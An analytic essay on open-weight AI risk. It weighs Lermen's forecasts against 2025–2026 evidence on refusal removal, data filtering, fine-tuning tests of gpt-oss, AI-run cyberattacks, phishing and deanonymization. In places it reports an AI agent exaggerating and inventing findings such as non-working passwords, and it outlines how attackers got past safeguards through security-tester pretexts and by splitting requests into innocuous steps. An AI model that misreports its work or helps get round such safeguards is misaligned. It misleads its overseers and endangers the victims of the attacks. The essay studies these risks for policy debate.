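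Lermen defends publishing his work by arguing that the marginal risk is low. This argument is stronger for his work than for a model release, because he withheld the Command R+ scaffolding and exact method.

### Less skill, more misuse

In the Llama 3 post, Lermen also claimed that the barriers to misuse would fall as models became stronger. A user would be able to ask a capable model to build its own scaffolding, or give it a paper on refusal ablation and ask it to remove its own safety training. In 2024, an attacker still needed some technical knowledge to build scaffolding or remove safety training.

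Later evidence supports the general claim, with a qualification. AI seems to have lowered the minimum skill an attacker needs, but skilled attackers still achieve more with it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a single French-speaking activist who used its model Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform. Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, though it chose the report's cases because they were notable. Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it had banned found that the ability to orchestrate AI tools now separates high-risk from low-risk actors better than technical skill does. But *Keep going bro, you've got this*, by Cisco's threat research group Talos, found that novices produced malicious tools with limited success, while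 advanced users achieved far more.

Anthropic's cases involve a closed model, so they do not test Lermen's more specific prediction that models would strip out their own safeguards.

### The 12-month forecast

In May 2024, Lermen estimated that such an agent would be able to attack a Russian arms industry facility and frame US intelligence services for it in about 12 months. Judging by the public record, his estimate was too early. The first comparable attack came to light four months after that period ended, and it involved a closed model under human supervision. No documented case includes such framing.

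Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes that attack. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

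The attackers got past Claude's safety training by posing as employees of cybersecurity firms testing defenses. A reader had described this kind of pretext to Lermen in 2023 and argued that a closed model could be enough, which turned out to be right for hacking. But Anthropic could still see the activity and ban the accounts.

Attacks without human supervision took longer to appear. Moyo (2026) reported in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* that an agent carried out an entire break-in of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, but this happened during OpenAI's own security testing of closed models, with no malicious user. In November 2026, 30 months after the forecast, Google announced the first fully automated attack by hostile hackers. According to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, the system worked out flaws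 from newly published software fixes and exploited them without human involvement, and the stolen data suggested that French websites were targets. The system combined frontier models with locally hosted ones, which are normally open-weight.

By then, open models had become strong enough for serious attacks. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judged that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Claude Mythos, the cybersecurity model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals* reported that Google had found a China-aligned group running an open model inside its victims' cloud systems, which left less of a trail than a commercial model would have.

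Closed models are probably overrepresented among documented attacks, because Anthropic can report what people do with Claude, but nobody can observe the use of privately run models in the same way.

There is less evidence on framing. In *Can AI-generated adversaries break TTP-based attribution?* (2026), researchers had agents imitate known state hacking groups on test networks, which made it significantly harder to identify attackers by their behavior. In live attacks, Anthropic saw hackers use stolen access keys, which made their activity look like that of the keys' owners. Neither amounts to framing an intelligence service. But Google attributed the November attack based on Russian-language comments in the code, which an attacker could plant. There is no sign that anyone did, though if a frame-up succeeded, public records would name the wrong attacker.

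## The argument against the evidence of 2025 and 2026

Lermen predicted in 2023 that open-weight models would become more dangerous as they became more capable. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI looked for this pattern in models of very different sizes. They measured the safety gap between each model as released and a copy without its safeguards.

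They used Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed the refusals by fine-tuning and, in every model except the largest, also by ablation. A multiple-choice test called WMDP then measured what each version knew about subjects close to weapons and hacking, using questions that are harmless in themselves. A second set of openly harmful requests, 283 of them about biological weapons, measured how often it complied. The researchers multiplied the two results:

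*effective dangerous capability = share of WMDP questions correct × share of harmful requests answered*

In the Llama 3 family, the biology score rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards barely changed the score but raised compliance from under 5% in most released models to as much as 95%. If every altered model complied 95% of the time, the biology score multiplied by the compliance rate would be 0.52 for the smallest and 0.81 for the largest. For most released models, the product was below 0.05 at every size. A developer who tests only the released version would therefore miss nearly all of the increase with model size.

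Another team found that always choosing the longest answer on the biology test scores 46%, so the 55% is less impressive than it looks. The smallest model may know very little, and the real growth may be steeper. But WMDP tests facts, many of them in textbooks, and the safety gap compares a model with a modified copy of itself, not with what an attacker could find elsewhere. Dombrowski and colleagues also found that fine-tuned copies, unlike ablated ones, gave noticeably worse answers to ordinary trivia questions. The multiple-choice tests in Lermen's 2023 experiment could not have detected this loss.

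The evidence on hacking is now more direct than a quiz. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes, published but not yet shipped to users, into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each.

In *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* (January 2026), Lermen also argued that a model's general ability can rise steadily while its chance of succeeding at a particular task jumps. One of his examples, borrowed from Andy Jones of Anthropic, is computer chess. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year, yet a grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against them in 2000 could expect to lose 90% ten years later. The example exaggerates the speed somewhat. The standard rating formula gives a player rated *d* points above an opponent an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so going from 90% to 10% takes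 a change of about 760 points, or 15 years at 50 points a year. The post does not mention open weights, but its argument implies that a developer may misjudge a new model by assuming it is safe because its predecessor did no harm, and the developer cannot recall the weights once they are released.

### Safeguards meant to survive release

Lermen and his co-authors had doubted that filtering the training data would work, because much of the knowledge useful for hacking or biological weapons also has harmless uses. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of filtering so far. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter discarded documents containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the main training data.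 A milder version used a small classifier late in training to keep some harmless documents that the strictest filter would have discarded. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens. The filtering was still effective after 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the parameters). Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had failed within several hundred steps.

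The computing for even 10,000 steps is cheap. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost $136 at an illustrative $4 per GPU-hour, less than Lermen spent on each model in 2023. O'Brien and colleagues admit that a few thousand more steps would add little to the cost. They think good training material may be the real obstacle, since WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on their data and tests. An attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. That would exclude most people, but only until someone paid for the attack and published the resulting model.

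The filtered models also did well on biology questions when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. A second defense, called circuit breaking, prevented this by disrupting the model's internal processing of a chosen subject. No combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. However, answering a question from one abstract is much easier than planning laboratory work from dozens of papers, and it is unclear how much a filtered model could do with access to many papers.

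Filtering does not seem to prevent behavior such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise facts from a small number of documents to help with a weapon, but can learn an attitude from almost any text. If so, filtering would have done little to stop the blackmail and harassment in Lermen's agent trials.

His objection about dual use is still a good one for hacking. The biology filter removes virology knowledge that a vaccine researcher needs as well as an attacker. A developer may accept that loss in a general-purpose model, but few would want to sell a programming model that lacks knowledge of security flaws. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) includes the dual-use question in one of its 16 open problems, which range from choosing training data to tracing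 altered copies after release.

Casper and colleagues agree with Lermen's first premise. They write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this laborious enough. They also report that inventors of defenses often claim their methods withstand training on thousands of examples, but the best result Casper and colleagues knew of from outside testers was resistance to several hundred training steps.

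### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tested what fine-tuning could do to it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They first trained a copy to stop refusing, which lowered its refusal rate to nearly 0% without a loss of general ability. They then trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology, where the copies could use a web browser, and in hacking, where they practiced on puzzles from security competitions.

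They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" risk. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. In outside tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above a leading open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in biology, chemistry or hacking, and OpenAI released gpt-oss's weights.

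This testing is close to what Lermen's paper recommended, and far more demanding than a $200 experiment. Wallace and colleagues gave the rival open models no extra training, so they probably overstated what gpt-oss added. But OpenAI chose the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the results. In the Transformer opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object to the lack of outside oversight and note that comparing each release with existing models means the standard keeps changing. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such fine-tuning tests before release.

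OpenAI had also filtered the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, with no clear effect on the model's biology scores. A model can learn a lot from half of a dataset, so this result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*.

### Lermen's later studies

Lermen's 2024 agents sent emails to simulated mailboxes, but in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), he and his co-authors tested personalized phishing emails on 101 people. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click a link, compared with 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails with some human help. With about 25 people per group, the true rate for the fully automated emails could be roughly 35% to 75%, but their advantage over generic phishing is too large to be explained by chance.

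The study compared AI with people rather than open models with closed ones, so it shows how well such emails work but not what releasing weights would add. The team also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model, judge the intent of emails, and it scored well above 90% with few false alarms.

Lermen's next large study, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), concerned privacy. The team selected 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed everything that directly identified them. An agent with web search correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and wrongly named 25. Each search cost $1 to $4. People who link to their own profiles are easier to find than people who are hiding, so the success rate would probably be lower in practice. The team withheld the agent and its exact prompts.

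In the accompanying post, *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen argues that refusals and usage monitoring cannot protect open models. He reports that some of the agents refused to help, but that small changes to the prompt avoided this. His method divides the work into steps that look like normal use, such as summarizing a profile or ranking candidates.

These results weaken the contrast between open and closed models. If users can get a commercial service to do the same work, withholding weights prevents less harm than Lermen's argument suggests. A provider can still review an account's whole pattern of use, where thousands of profile searches may stand out even if each request looks innocent. Lermen thinks such misuse is hard to detect, and his study did not measure how often a provider would catch it.

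Lermen's most recent post devoted to open release, *Model welfare and open source* (November 2025), makes a different argument. If AI systems can suffer, he writes, releasing their weights would let anyone run unlimited copies and mistreat them, with no way to stop it later. He asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro what they thought, in some cases after showing them a story about an uploaded human mind that people copy and torture. A reader objected that this was one-sided, since a company can also alter, abuse or delete a model, and asked how open-weight models would answer. The models' replies are weak evidence because Lermen had primed them. His point about irreversibility does not rely on the replies, but it applies only if AI systems can suffer.

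### The debate in 2026

By 2026, removing refusals no longer took much skill. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 ablated models in May, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report. One security executive told NPR that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it. This fits Lermen's prediction that the barriers would fall, though the cause was free software that automates the process rather than models stripping out their own safeguards.

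NPR's evidence of misuse is anecdotal. For example, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. The number of models does not show how many people use them or for what, and some uses, such as security research, are legitimate. The developer of one removal tool told NPR that AI is a tool like a search engine, and that unrestricted models available only to the powerful would "lock in power structure forever". *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) had similarly warned of "digital feudalism" if the best models stay behind paywalls.

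In July 2026, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the open-weight Kimi K3 could stand "toe-to-toe" with proprietary frontier models. Scott Alexander writes in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, that Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed one of that month's public letters supporting open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open models without dangerous capabilities.

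Alexander is neutral on a ban. He estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, so if companies learn to control theirs, they will have six months to warn people and prepare. He also expects governments to act after a first serious incident of hacking or bioterrorism, well before the worst becomes possible. He concedes that there may be no small attack first, because bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress is so fast.

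The six months would help even if dangerous abilities appear as suddenly as Lermen expects, because closed models would normally develop them first. But the developer has to notice the abilities and tell others, and defenders have to finish their repairs before an open model catches up. If Kimi K3 was as good as Willison thought, defenders may have less than six months.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who writes as antirez, considers open weights the mildest AI risk. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory, as in OpenAI's accidental break-in at Hugging Face. He writes that one person with access could leak a closed model, which is only a few terabytes of data, whereas developers test open models before releasing them. He also argues that volunteers who maintain open-source software need capable models to find its security flaws, since attackers will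 get such models anyway.

Sanfilippo's argument about leaks is a good reason to secure the laboratories, but a leak might never happen, whereas a release is certain to make the model available to everyone. His argument about defenders is stronger. Lambert, in *Interconnects*, likewise warned in April 2026 that restricting open models in response to Claude Mythos could weaken cybersecurity. Sanfilippo trusts filtering more than the evidence allows. He thinks a model that never learned a science could not make up for it from the limited text it can read at once, but nobody has properly tested this on difficult tasks.

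In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Yoav Artzi (2026) complains that self-interest on all sides has made the debate shallow. Open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, while Nvidia benefits when many companies train models and academics need open models for their research. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, says his own research needs them too. He still takes the safety concerns seriously, comparing imperfect safeguards to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table. He also asks who will pay to train open models, which cost far more in hardware and energy than open-source software does.

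### Policy and the Chinese models

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of developers and of policy in the EU, the United States, China and the UK, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. It proposes tiers of access that depend on a model's demonstrated safety, much as Özcan and colleagues do.

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose what it calls systemic risk. Developers of models that do pose such a risk have to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. Astral Codex Ten reported that parts of the Trump administration leaned against open weights because of China but had not asked for a full ban.

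American developers can have only a limited effect by withholding their weights, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. If a company is four months ahead of the next open developer, withholding its weights delays open access to that level of capability by at most four months. If it is behind, withholding them doesn't delay access at all, though it may still keep a few specialized abilities from spreading. When Lermen asked Meta to reconsider in 2023, Meta had the most capable open-weight model and could have delayed the spread of that level of capability. By late 2026, anyone making a similar request would have to persuade several Chinese companies at once. Artzi suspects that these companies are serving their government's industrial policy, in which case they may not be free to agree.
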